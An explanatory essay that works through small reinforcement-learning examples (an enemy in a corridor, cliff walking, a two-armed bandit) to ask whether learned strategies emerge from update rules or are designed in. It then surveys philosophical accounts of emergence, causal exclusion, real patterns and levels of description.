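# Do the strategies of learning agents emerge from low-level learning, or must they be designed in?

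## How small learning updates can add up to a strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers call the program an agent. Its environment is everything it interacts with, which may be a board game, a simulated aircraft or a real warehouse. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) and the next state. It then changes its stored numbers slightly and repeats the process, often millions of times. Each change, or update, concerns one action or one prediction. But people who watch the trained agent tend to describe it in much broader terms, saying that it explores, avoids enemies or plans.

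Such words refer to strategies, meaning patterns that span many actions. People disagree about whether the learning updates produce strategies on their own or a designer has to supply at least part of the structure. That structure could be, for example, a stock of skills that each last several steps (called options) and a higher level of the agent that chooses among them. The disagreement is easier to follow with a few cases small enough to work through every update by hand.

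### Reward, value and the update rules

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and the policy alone is enough to determine its behaviour (Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The policy can be a lookup table in a small problem, but is usually a neural network in a large one.

Reward is what the agent receives at a single step, while value is a prediction of all the reward still to come. A state that gives no reward can have a high value because states with high rewards tend to follow it. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 counts as −10 on the present step, −9 one step later and −8.1 two steps later. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some step onward, and the agent's task is to maximize the expected return.

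Many agents store an action value Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. It is the current estimate of the return that follows from taking a in s. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q is greedy. Learning consists of correcting these estimates, and the usual correction moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target. In the method called Sarsa it looks like this:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

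S is the state, A the action that the agent took, R the reward that followed, S′ the next state and A′ the action that the agent picks there. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. At 0.5 it goes halfway to the target and at 1 it goes all the way. (The name comes from the five symbols S, A, R, S′, A′.)

If the policy is partly random, A′ is partly luck. Expected Sarsa takes out the luck by averaging over the actions available in S′:

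Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ Σₐ π(a|S′) Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Here π(a|S′) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state S′, and Σₐ tells the reader to sum over all the actions. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, puts the largest action value in place of the average:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

The target in Sarsa depends on the action the agent will actually take next, even if it is a mistake, whereas the target in Q-learning depends on the best action it could take.

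Policy-gradient methods skip the table of action values and adjust the policy directly. Write θ for the weights of the policy, often the weights of a neural network, and π(A|S, θ) for the probability that the policy with those weights picks A in S. The classic version, REINFORCE, waits until the episode is over and then makes this change for each step of it:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(A|S, θ)

G is the return from that step to the end of the episode. The last factor, the gradient of the log probability, is the direction of weight change that most quickly makes A more likely in S. A positive return therefore makes the action more likely next time and a negative return makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the return. With discounting, Sutton and Barto also multiply the change by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began.

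These rules are decades old, but Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still teach the field through them. None of the formulas has a term that represents a route, a trap or an enemy.

Even so, Sutton and Barto credit a rule of this kind with something close to planning. Their opening example is a noughts-and-crosses player that stores one number for each board position, estimating its chance of winning from there. Undecided positions start at 0.5. After each of its greedy moves, the player shifts the number for the earlier position a little towards the number for the later one. Such a player, they write, would learn to set up traps several moves long for a shortsighted opponent, without modelling the opponent or searching through sequences of moves. It does start with some knowledge, since it uses the rules of the game to see where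 each of its own moves would lead. They present the traps as a consequence of the method but report no experiment, so a simpler case is worth checking number by number.

### An enemy in a corridor

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of numbered cells with an enemy in cell 0. At each step, it can move towards the enemy or away from it. Contact with the enemy ends the episode with a reward of −10, and every other reward is 0. The discount rate is 0.9 and all action values start at 0. The agent normally takes the action with the higher value, but with probability 0.1 it takes the other one.

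Set the step size to 1, so that each update replaces the old estimate outright. Sutton and Barto note that expected Sarsa can safely do this when all the randomness comes from the policy and none from the environment, as is the case here. Now let the agent try a step towards the enemy from cell 1, then from cell 2, then from cell 3. Expected Sarsa gives:

- From cell 1, the step makes contact and nothing follows, so the value is −10.
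- From cell 2, the step leads to cell 1 and pays 0. In cell 1 the agent will step away (value 0) with probability 0.9 and blunder into the enemy (value −10) with probability 0.1. The average is −1, and discounting makes it −0.9.
- From cell 3, the same sum gives 0.9 × (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × −0.9) = −0.081.

Stepping away still has the value 0 in all three cells, so the agent retreats from each of them, even though the enemy cannot touch it in cell 3 and nobody has written a rule about distance. An observer would say that the agent keeps away from the enemy, but all it has is a column of numbers that shrink with distance.

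Under Q-learning, stepping toward the enemy from cell 1 is again worth −10. The target for stepping from cell 2 to cell 1 uses only the better action in cell 1, stepping away, which is worth 0, and leaves out the chance of a slip. The value of stepping from cell 2 to cell 1 is therefore 0.9 × 0 = 0, the same as the value of retreating. So the Q-learning agent steps back in cell 1 but is indifferent everywhere else. As long as the agent keeps slipping, the enemy catches it on one in ten of its visits to cell 1.

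| Step towards the enemy from | Expected Sarsa, first pass | Expected Sarsa, after many passes in a long corridor | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Cell 2 | −0.9 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | −0.081 | −0.096 | 0 |

The order of the visits matters at first. If the agent had tried cell 3 first and cell 1 last, the first pass would have left cells 2 and 3 at 0. The negative values would then have taken more passes to spread outward, because each update carries them back by only one cell. After many passes, the values for stepping away also turn slightly negative (about −0.1 in cell 1 and −0.01 in cell 2), but stepping away remains the better action throughout.

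We can also predict what would change the behaviour. On the first pass, each extra cell multiplies the value by the discount rate times the slip probability, here 0.09, so halving the slip probability halves the value at cell 2. If the slip probability is 0, the agent no longer avoids cell 1, and expected Sarsa has the same values as Q-learning. With the original slip probability, the agent would enter cell 1 for a one-off reward of 2 but not for one of 0.5.

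The review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes a similar calculation from psychiatric research, in which Zorowitz and colleagues added a parameter to Q-learning for how strongly the agent expects its own future avoidance to fail. Raising that parameter alone made fear spread to situations far from the threat. In ordinary Q-learning, earlier states are not penalised if the agent can still avoid the threat later, which is why cell 2 carries no penalty in the corridor. The model is meant to explain excessive avoidance in anxiety, so the same calculation can produce sensible or pathological behaviour, depending on how often the agent actually fails to avoid the threat.

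Policy-gradient learning also produces the corridor result, but in a different way. Suppose an episode has three steps towards the enemy, from cells 3, 2 and 1. The returns are −8.1, −9 and −10, and each makes the action before it less likely. Here the randomness comes from the policy instead of the slip, so training can reduce it. As steps into the enemy from cell 1 become rare, cell 2 becomes safer and training discourages entering cell 1 less strongly. The agent keeps what it has already learned because a return of 0 produces no update.

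### When the enemy moves

It would be wrong to conclude that Q-learning cannot produce an agent that keeps its distance. The maximum cancels only those dangers that the agent's own best action can escape. Suppose that the floor is slippery, so that one step in ten goes the wrong way whatever the agent chose. Then even the best action in cell 1, stepping away, is worth about −1.09. It fails one time in ten, which alone costs 1, and the rest is the smaller danger that remains in cell 2. Stepping into cell 1 from cell 2 comes to about −0.88, retreating comes to about −0.11, and the Q-learning agent backs off like the other one. The blunders are as frequent as before. They have only moved from the agent's choice into the environment. (With chance in the environment a step size of 1 no longer works. These are the values that many updates with a shrinking step size approach in a long corridor.)

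A moving enemy has the same effect. The state must now include the distance between agent and enemy, since the agent can no longer locate the danger from its own cell number alone. Suppose that after each of the agent's moves, the enemy lunges two cells towards it with probability 0.1 and otherwise stands still. At distance 1, the agent's best action is to step back to distance 2, where a lunge still reaches it one time in ten, so that action is worth about −1.09, as on the slippery floor. From distance 2, Q-learning settles on about −1.88 for a step closer and −0.11 for a step back. At distance 4, a step closer puts the agent at distance 3, where a lunge can't reach it. That step is still worth only about −0.11, against almost 0 for retreating, because a lunge would leave the enemy one cell away. The Q-learning agent therefore stays well away from this enemy, and an expected Sarsa agent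 would add a further margin for its own exploratory moves.

Whether an agent keeps away from an enemy or only avoids touching it depends on the combination of the update rule, the slips and how the enemy moves, none of which is itself a rule about keeping away.

### The same contrast at the edge of a cliff

The corridor is a simplified version of Sutton and Barto's well-known cliff-walking task. In that task, the agent must cross a grid from a start square to a goal, with a cliff along the edge between them. Each step earns a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. The agent takes the action it currently estimates to be best, except that with probability 0.1 it picks one at random. This rule is called ε-greedy, where ε (epsilon) is the probability of a random pick.

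Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, right along the cliff's edge. Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning did worse during training because its random actions sometimes took it over the edge. The corridor example showed the same contrast, with a stationary enemy instead of a cliff. Sutton and Barto add that if ε shrank gradually to zero, both methods would end up on the shortest route. The reluctance in the corridor likewise disappears when the slips stop.

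The simulations in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) repeated the result with a higher rate of random actions, 0.3. The Sarsa agent stayed at what the article calls a "safe distance" from the cliff, while the Q-learning agent walked directly above it. The general reason, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that under a fixed ε, Sarsa converges to the values of the ε-greedy policy itself, which account for falls. This can make Sarsa attractive to engineers. *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2024) uses the cliff example to explain why Sarsa can beat the maximising rule in practice, although in theory the maximising rule should yield the better policy.

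The corridor example leaves out some complications. Van Seijen and colleagues, whose cliff results Sutton and Barto reproduce, compared the methods across a range of step sizes. They explain the Q-learning curves by suggesting that the agent first finds detours some way from the cliff and only later tightens them into the route along the edge. Someone who watched only the early episodes would therefore have thought the agent was cautious. Over 100,000 episodes, plain Sarsa came close to expected Sarsa only at a step size of 0.1. At large step sizes, plain Sarsa's values diverged and its policy got worse again after a good start. Expected Sarsa reached the same long-run return at every step size they tried. The safe path therefore depends on the settings as well as the learning rule, so knowing that an agent uses Sarsa is not enough to be certain that it will learn that path.

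### Exploring without a rule for exploring

In a small case, learning updates alone can also produce exploration, which means trying actions to see what rewards they bring, but they easily fail to do so. Exploration seems more likely than avoidance to need designing in, because avoidance is at least driven by punishment.

In a simple example, an agent plays a slot machine with two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 2. The agent is purely greedy, with no random choices, and its step size is 0.5. There is no next state, so each pull moves the agent's estimate of that arm's value halfway towards the payout.

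Suppose both values start at 5, far above anything the machine can pay, and the agent pulls the worse arm first. Its value drops to 3. The other arm, still at 5, now looks better, so the agent pulls it and its value drops to 3.5. That is still the higher value, so the agent pulls the same arm again, and its value falls to 2.75. The worse arm, at 3, now looks better, so the agent returns to it and its value falls to 2. From then on the better arm stays ahead, as its value falls to 2.375, then 2.1875, and on towards 2 without going below it. (If a computer's rounding makes the two values equal, one more pull of the worse arm lowers its value to 1.5, and the better arm then stays ahead.) The agent has tried both arms, gone back to check, and settled on the better one.

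Suppose instead that both values start at 0 and the agent breaks the tie by pulling the worse arm. That arm's value rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. The better arm stays at 0 because the agent never pulls it, and a greedy agent will continue this way forever. The two agents differ only in their starting values. If the shared starting value is above 1, the first pull of the worse arm lowers that arm's value, so the agent switches to the better one. The agent stays with the worse arm if the starting value is below 1, because the first pull then raises its value.

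Sutton and Barto call this device optimistic initial values and tested it on 2,000 randomly generated machines with ten arms and noisy payouts. The arms' true values clustered around 0. A greedy agent whose estimates started at 5 did worse at first than an agent that started at 0 and acted at random a tenth of the time, but it did better later. They regard the device as "a simple trick" that is far from a general method, because the drive to explore wears off. If the machine changes later, nothing prompts the agent to explore again. Noise is another weakness, as the textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* points out, because a good action that happens to pay badly on its first few tries can end up with a low value that never recovers.

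The usual alternatives are rules that somebody wrote to make the agent explore. The simplest is to choose some actions at random. With an ε of 0.1, the stuck agent that started at 0 picks an arm at random on a tenth of its pulls, and half of those land on the better arm. It therefore takes about 20 pulls on average to try the better arm. One try is enough, because that arm's value jumps from 0 to 1 and overtakes the value of the worse arm, which is still rising towards 1. But the agent then keeps choosing the worse arm on one pull in twenty for as long as ε stays at 0.1. In Sutton and Barto's ten-armed tests, ε-greedy choice at 0.1 usually found the best arm but never selected it more than 91% of the time. Purely greedy choice from a start of 0 found the best arm in only about a third of the problems.

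A novelty bonus directs the search better. In the version that Sutton and Barto present, the agent picks the action with the largest

Q(a) + c √(ln t / N(a))

where t counts the steps so far, N(a) counts how often the agent has chosen a, ln is the natural logarithm and c sets the weight of the bonus. An arm that the agent has never tried automatically comes first, so on the two-armed machine the agent tries both arms within two pulls, whatever the starting values. After that the bonus of a neglected arm creeps upward until the agent checks it again, at longer and longer intervals. On the ten-armed machines this did best overall. It is harder to use in problems with very many states, where the agent may never meet the same state twice and plain counts lose their meaning. Some designers instead add the bonus to the reward itself, and the field then speaks of an intrinsic reward.

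All three agents explore. For the random rule and the bonus, specific lines of code make the agent explore. The agent with optimistic values has no code for exploring, and it explores because its values start at 5 instead of 0. A programmer chose that 5, though, and may have chosen it to make the agent explore.

### Two claims, and the places where design can enter

That last case shows why "the strategy emerged from the updates" should be split into two claims. The first, about origin, is that nobody put the strategy in. The second, about modelling, is that someone who knows the updates and the environment can derive or predict the strategy from them. Both hold in the corridor, at least for the rule about distance. Nobody wrote that rule, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to derive it and the conditions under which it disappears.

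Whether a strategy came from learning and whether anyone can predict it are separate questions. The ε-greedy agent's exploration is easy to predict, but it comes entirely from the designer. A large network, by contrast, might acquire a strategy that nobody supplied and that nobody can work out without running the whole training process. Philosophers use the term "weak emergence" for properties that follow from the parts but can be found only by working through the interactions. So evidence that no one programmed a behaviour doesn't show that anyone can predict it, and a successful prediction doesn't show whether the behaviour was learned or designed.

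A further difficulty for the origin claim is that designers can shape an agent's strategy in many ways without writing it down. In a study recounted by Sutton and Barto, Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola (2016) used one-step Sarsa to train a simulated glider to gain height in turbulent rising air. Before training it acted at random and sank. After a few hundred episodes of two and a half simulated minutes each, it climbed by spiralling inside the rising column, much as birds do. The spiral came from the learning updates and nobody had programmed it, but the team had done a good deal of searching for conditions in which it would emerge. They first tried the obvious reward, the height gained by the end of the episode with a large penalty for hitting the ground, and learning failed. Learning worked best with a reward every second that combined the speed and acceleration of the upward wind.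 The team also chose which signals the glider could sense, divided each into three coarse bands, limited the actions to small changes of wing angle and bank, and reduced the randomness of its choices on a fixed schedule.

Sutton and Barto write that reinforcement learning "by no means entails a tabula rasa view" and that prior knowledge can be critical for learning efficiently. They advise using the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may find ways to capture them but lose the game. They recommend putting hints about method in the starting policy or starting values, where later experience can correct them.

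The places where a designer can influence a strategy without writing it include at least these:

| Place | In the examples above | What a change there does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −10 for contact | At 0, no cell is worse than any other and the agent has nothing to avoid |
| Inputs | The distance to a moving enemy | Without it, the agent cannot tell a safe cell from a dangerous one |
| Actions | Single steps towards or away | An option such as "run to the far end" would supply the retreat ready-made |
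| Learning rule and its settings | Expected Sarsa or Q-learning, step size, discount rate | Decides whether danger spreads beyond cell 1, and how far |
| Starting values or starting policy | 5 or 0 for each arm | Decides whether a greedy agent tries both arms |
| Exploration rule | Slips, random choice, novelty bonus | Makes the agent search, and under Sarsa also makes it cautious |
| Architecture | A plain table, with no separate levels or modules | A network's form can favour some policies; Sutton and Barto call this often the main reason for learning a policy directly |
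| Environment and training data | An enemy that stands still or lunges | Turns a Q-learning agent that avoids contact into one that keeps its distance |

Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a strategy emerged from learning or was designed in. Suppose a designer wants a Q-learning agent to stay out of cell 1 and gives it a penalty of 0.9 for each step from cell 2 into that cell. The value of that step becomes −0.9, the same value that expected Sarsa reached on its first pass without a penalty. Both agents now prefer to retreat when they are in cell 2, and only someone who has read the reward function can tell that the designer intended this in one of them.

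## What philosophers mean by emergence and by levels of description

The idea of emergence is about 150 years old. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim follows the usual practice of tracing it to John Stuart Mill. The idea is that as systems grow more complex, they begin to show new properties that nobody could predict from the laws of simpler systems. Philosophers have since defined emergence more precisely, but their definitions conflict. The corridor agent's habit of keeping its distance is emergent under some definitions and not under others, and under at least one the answer depends on the observer.

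### Deducible in principle

In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers (2002) distinguishes strong from weak emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the truths about the lower level, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. If strong emergence exists, physics needs extra fundamental laws. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could still not deduce what it is like to see red. He also thinks that a perfect reasoner who knew the physical facts and the facts about consciousness could deduce all of chemistry, biology and economics.

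A strategy in a learning program is not a candidate for strong emergence. Anyone who has the code, the starting values, the random numbers and the environment can rerun the program and get every move again, and the strategy is a pattern in those moves. That is as true of a network with billions of weights as of the corridor agent's little table. (Some hardware adds stray variation of its own. A log of those accidents then has to go in with the other inputs.)

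Philosophers still argue about strong emergence. Wilson (2024) defends it as possible in principle in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, along with a weak form that fits a purely physical world. In *Weak Emergence*, Mark Bedau (1997) calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same few papers, by then about 25 years old, as evidence that it is useful to science. The dispute matters a great deal for consciousness, but it has little bearing on whether an agent learned to stay away from an enemy.

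### Derivable only by simulation

Bedau's definition of weak emergence is stricter than "unexpected". It applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

The standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each alive or dead. A living square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. A two-by-two block never changes, which can be confirmed by counting neighbours. A five-square shape called the R pentomino keeps producing new shapes for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run it. Bedau, in *Downward Causation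 and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, contrasts this with a rule under which a dead square comes alive as soon as any neighbour is alive, and then never dies. Under that rule, a single living square grows into an ever larger block, and anyone can work out its size at step one million without computing the steps before it.

By this standard the corridor agent's caution is not emergent, because we can predict what the agent will do in cell 40 without training one. After many passes in a long corridor, a step towards the enemy from cell n is worth about −10 × 0.098ⁿ⁻¹. (The 0.098 is the smaller root of 0.81r² − r + 0.09 = 0, which comes from writing each cell's value in terms of its neighbours' values.) But the contents of the table after the 37th move of a particular run depend on where the slips occurred, and probably the only way to get them is to replay the run.

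Weakly emergent behaviour can still be predictable. In a variant of Life where a cell survives only if it has exactly three living neighbours, every starting pattern quickly collapses into a few still or blinking shapes. Anybody can forecast the collapse after watching some runs. Bedau still counts it as weakly emergent, because the forecast rests on experience and not on a derivation from the rule. This divides the claim about modelling into one about forecasting and one about derivation. Somebody who has seen hundreds of training runs may be able to forecast which strategy the next one will produce without knowing how to derive it from the updates.

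Bedau's most useful example for thinking about strategies compares two streams of gliders, which are five-square patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. Suppose an irregular mess of squares happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, and elsewhere a "glider gun" emits six just like them. The histories of the individual squares explain both streams. But the gun would have emitted the same stream even if many of those details had been different, and the mess would not. Bedau concludes that the gun is a real large-scale structure, while the mess produced its stream by accident.

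Learning agents can produce both kinds of thing. In cells 2 and beyond, the Q-learning agent values its two actions equally. If it breaks ties at random, it will retreat six times in a row about once in 64 tries, and someone who saw only those six moves would call it cautious. The expected Sarsa agent retreats because it learns a higher value for retreat, whatever order it visits the cells in, as long as it visits each one often enough. Retraining both agents with fresh random numbers distinguishes the two cases.

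*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that defining weak emergence by what nobody can derive makes it a notion only about knowledge, not about the world. The paper also objects that Bedau's original wording counts plain large-scale randomness as emergent. That seems right, since a long record of coin flips has no shortcut either. The glider-gun condition answers much of this second objection, because a particular sequence of flips does not recur when the random numbers change.

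### Whether the strategy has any work left to do

Even a strategy that reappears on every run might not cause anything. The best-known reason to think so is Kim's exclusion argument, which was originally about mind and brain. It rests on the principle that no event has more than a single sufficient cause, as stated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*.

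This applies to the agent as it steps back from cell 2. The table holds about −0.98 for going forward and −0.01 for going back, the program picks the larger number, and this time there is no slip. Together, these are sufficient for the step. The phrase "it keeps away from the enemy" then adds no cause, whether it is only another name for the numbers or refers to something over and above them, which would have nothing left to cause.

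Bedau accepts the first of those options and considers it harmless. The large-scale cause consists of the small causes added up over time, so the two can't compete. A glider gun that fires every 46 steps makes a square in its path come alive every 46 steps through the rule for single squares. The account isn't circular either, because the effect comes later than its cause. This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but Bedau also concedes that the strategy has no causal power beyond that of the small causes, which was most of what Kim wanted.

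List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, go further by treating a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. They argue that the exclusion principle then holds in some cases and fails in others. The corridor shows how it might fail. If the −0.98 were changed to −0.97, or to −3, the agent would still retreat, but if it were raised above the value for going back, the agent would advance. The difference-maker is therefore the order of the two values, which countless different tables share, rather than the exact number. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to this account, offers a rival theory, and doubts that the exclusion principle really fails for difference-making.

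For learning agents the most telling response is a question that Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, takes up. If the exclusion argument works, does it make an illusion of all causation above fundamental physics? An update is itself a fairly high-level event, since "−0.98" is a convenient name for a pattern of electric charge in a memory chip. An argument that takes away the strategy's causal work and keeps going downward will take away the update's as well. Nobody can therefore use it to show that the updates do the real work and the strategy is a mere shadow. (Some researchers have proposed numerical measures of how much causal work each level does, which is a different and more practical project.)

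### Patterns that save effort

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) distinguishes three ways of predicting a system, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, we assume that its components will do what they normally do. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do what makes sense given those beliefs and goals. With each step up, prediction takes much less work but becomes somewhat less accurate.

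His example is again the Game of Life, which can contain a working computer and therefore a chess program. Such a construction could fill about ten trillion squares. Someone who knew it was playing chess could ignore the squares and predict what it will do by working out White's best move. The prediction would usually be right, though a flaw in the program or stray debris could spoil it.

For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if the data can be compressed, meaning that some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few specks of noise, describing it as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes far fewer.

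We can apply this test to the corridor agents. Listing 1,000 moves one by one, each either towards the enemy or away, takes 1,000 bits. The expected Sarsa agent retreats except when it slips, one time in ten, so an efficient code needs only about 470 bits to record where the slips occurred, plus a line to state the rule. "Keeps its distance" is therefore a real pattern in that agent's behaviour. For the Q-learning agent that breaks ties at random, the same description saves no bits in cells 2 and beyond, and the only real pattern is "retreats when the enemy is in the next cell".

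The test can also show that an observer has picked a poor description. The corridor agent's only input is its cell number, so if someone moves the enemy to the far end of the corridor after training, the agent will walk straight into it. "Heads for the far end" and "avoids the enemy" fit the original record equally well, but the first is the better predictor once the enemy moves. Dennett thinks that some such disputes have no answer. Two observers might ascribe different beliefs to the same person and predict that person's behavior equally well over the long run, yet disagree about important cases, with no deeper fact to settle the disagreement. Unresolvable disputes should be less common with simulated agents, because an experimenter can change the environment and see what the agent does.

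A real pattern need not have a matching rule behind it. Dennett produced his bars in two ways. One program printed sharp bars and then added noise. The other started from fuzzy clusters of dots and repeatedly changed small groups of neighbouring dots to their majority colour, until edges appeared that no instruction had specified. He expects "self-designing systems" to arrive at good rules in much the same way, without needing to write them down, just as a bird's wing need not contain the principles of aerodynamics. (Others, especially Jerry Fodor, held that the pattern must also exist as a structure inside the head.) The criterion therefore cannot be used to tell whether a strategy was designed in or emerged from learning.

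Compression may also be too easy to achieve. Millhouse (2021) proposes the stricter rule that a short program must be enough to translate the physical system into the pattern. This guards against reading a clever plan into almost any behaviour through an elaborate enough interpretation.

### Marr's three levels and List's map between levels

People who speak of a "higher level" often have in mind the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982) for understanding any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. For the corridor agent, the three levels are the task of maximizing the expected return, the update rule with its table, and the chip.

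In Marr's scheme, the two learning rules differ in what they compute in the corridor, not just in how they compute it, because only expected Sarsa counts the agent's future slips. Cell 1 is a bad place for an agent that will slip, so we can predict the retreat from the task alone, without following any of the updates.

So we can model a strategy either from the updates below it or from the task above it. Predicting it from the task works only if learning finds a good solution. The greedy slot-machine agent that started at 0 never found the obvious best strategy, and only its updates explain why.

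In *Levels* (2019), the philosopher Christian List distinguishes three kinds of level that people confuse. Levels of description are languages, levels of explanation are the terms in which someone answers a "why" question, and ontological levels concern what facts there are. List connects levels with a map in which each complete lower-level state determines exactly one higher-level state, though many lower-level states can share the same higher-level one. For the corridor agent, the map goes from tables of values to preferred moves, and a vast number of tables correspond to "prefers to retreat from cell 2".

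An observer's description of a strategy, such as "keeps its distance", can still report a fact about the agent, because the table determines whether the agent prefers to retreat. So the common remark that a strategy is "just a description" doesn't show that there is no fact to describe. The two levels can also differ in whether they are deterministic. If a program draws its slips from a pseudo-random number generator, it is fully deterministic line by line, but the best available statement at the level of moves is that it retreats nine times in ten.

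### Design, observation, surprise

None of the accounts so far gives the designer a role. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike behaviour in programs and robots, had to think about the designer because they kept announcing emergence in systems they had written themselves. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test to bring some order to this. (A longer version has the title *Design, Observation, Surprise!*) A system passes if it meets three conditions:

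- **Design.** The designer built it by describing local interactions between components, in a language L1.
- **Observation.** An observer who knows the design fully describes the system's global behaviour over time, in a language L2.
- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 differ, and the causal link between them is not obvious to the observer.

Simulated wasps pass Ronald and colleagues' test for emergence. Each wasp places bricks according to a lookup table of local brick arrangements, and the result looks strikingly like a real nest. A wall-following robot fails the test. Its builder, Luc Steels, gave it two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, and called the wall-following emergent because the robot never senses that it is keeping an equal distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues agree that the robot's design and its observed behaviour are described in different languages, but they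 find the wall-following too easy to deduce from the two behaviours.

The corridor agent is in the same position as the robot. L1 includes cells, two actions, a reward of −10 for contact and an update formula. L2 includes "keeps its distance", which is not in any L1 rule. Steels would presumably call this behaviour emergent. It fails the test of Ronald and colleagues for anyone who has worked through the calculations, but may well pass for someone who has only read the formula.

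The design condition is harder to meet than it looks. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) applies the test to robots whose controllers come from simulated evolution, and concludes that the robots pass. It also notes in passing that designers usually write the fitness function, the score that decides which robots survive, in the terms of L2. This point deserves more weight, because if the score counts pieces of rubbish collected, then "it collects rubbish" was in the design from the start, and only the manner of collecting is left to emerge. Reward works the same way in reinforcement learning. Reddy and colleagues searched for a reward that would make the simulated glider climb, but the reward that taught it to spiral had no term for spirals.

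In an early post, *Thoughts on emergence*, Chalmers (1990) called a property emergent if it is interesting and the designer was not aiming at it. He borrows the example of an operating system that overloads at about 35 users, although no line of its code contains the number 35. He contrasts this with an ordinary business program, where "you only get out what you put in". By this definition, the corridor agent's caution is emergent if its designer only wanted to prevent contact, but not if the designer chose expected Sarsa because it makes agents cautious, even though the code and the caution are the same in both cases. This is awkward for a theory of what goes on in the agent, but about right for an account of what "designed in" means.

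### Whether emergence survives being understood

Ronald and colleagues say that a behaviour may stop counting as emergent once people are used to it. Their example is a 1987 program in which simulated birds follow three steering rules: avoid crowding, match the neighbours' heading, and stay near the neighbours. The birds form a flock that parts around obstacles and joins up again. This was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but computer graphics then adopted the technique and everybody got used to it, so they suggest that it no longer qualifies. Chalmers likewise calls emergence a psychological property.

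Bedau gives the opposite answer. He holds that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovers a short cut for a class of systems, then it was always a mistake to call those systems weakly emergent. By this reasoning, the corridor agent's caution was not emergent even before anyone did the arithmetic, and flocking is as emergent now as it was in 1987. A notebook page called *Emergent Properties* gives a reason to prefer this type of answer. Scientists usually invent the low-level theory to explain something they have already seen, so a definition based on whether anyone foresaw the result makes emergence depend on what people happened to notice first.

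Both answers are defensible, and they have different consequences for the two claims about strategies. Understanding how a strategy arises does not change the claim about its origin. A programmer may see why three steering rules produce a flock, but it is still true that nobody wrote a rule for the flock as a whole. The claim about modelling, however, depends on understanding. An observer who can get from L1 to L2 has modelled the strategy, so emergence in the sense of Ronald and colleagues ends when modelling succeeds.

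Some surprise persists, as when Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer whose evolved robot picks up 72% of the litter in an office. The engineer can't explain that performance in terms of the robot's sensors and motors. If the client moves to another building, the engineer can only evolve the robot again. Most people who train large networks will recognise this situation.

### Agents made of agents

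Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a complication, because the parts can look like agents too. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has asked when a whole and its parts, such as a company and its employees, should both count as agents. Kulveit's working test, taken from Dennett, is whether it helps to take the intentional stance towards both levels. The whole can be a weaker agent than its parts, as with a university tea society. Kulveit wants a mathematical theory in which whole and part are the same kind of object, can hold different beliefs, and can have goals about each other, but doesn't yet know of a good one.

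A toy model that others have suggested in reply shows how agency can be present at one level of description and absent at another. In this model, a choice is intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Two people play a guessing game in which each of them flips a coin. Flipping the coin can be the single best choice for either player, if that player expects the opponent to predict anything less random. It can never be the single best choice for the pair, because the pair could simply pick the outcome it likes best, and a lottery over outcomes can't be better than the best outcome in it. By this definition, the game contains two individual agents but no joint agent.

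The main objection is that human minds are poor examples of groups of agents. One critic of the proposal says that a single mind can be treated as such a group but that doing so isn't very useful, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The critic also expects advanced AI systems to have separate components that don't behave much like agents.

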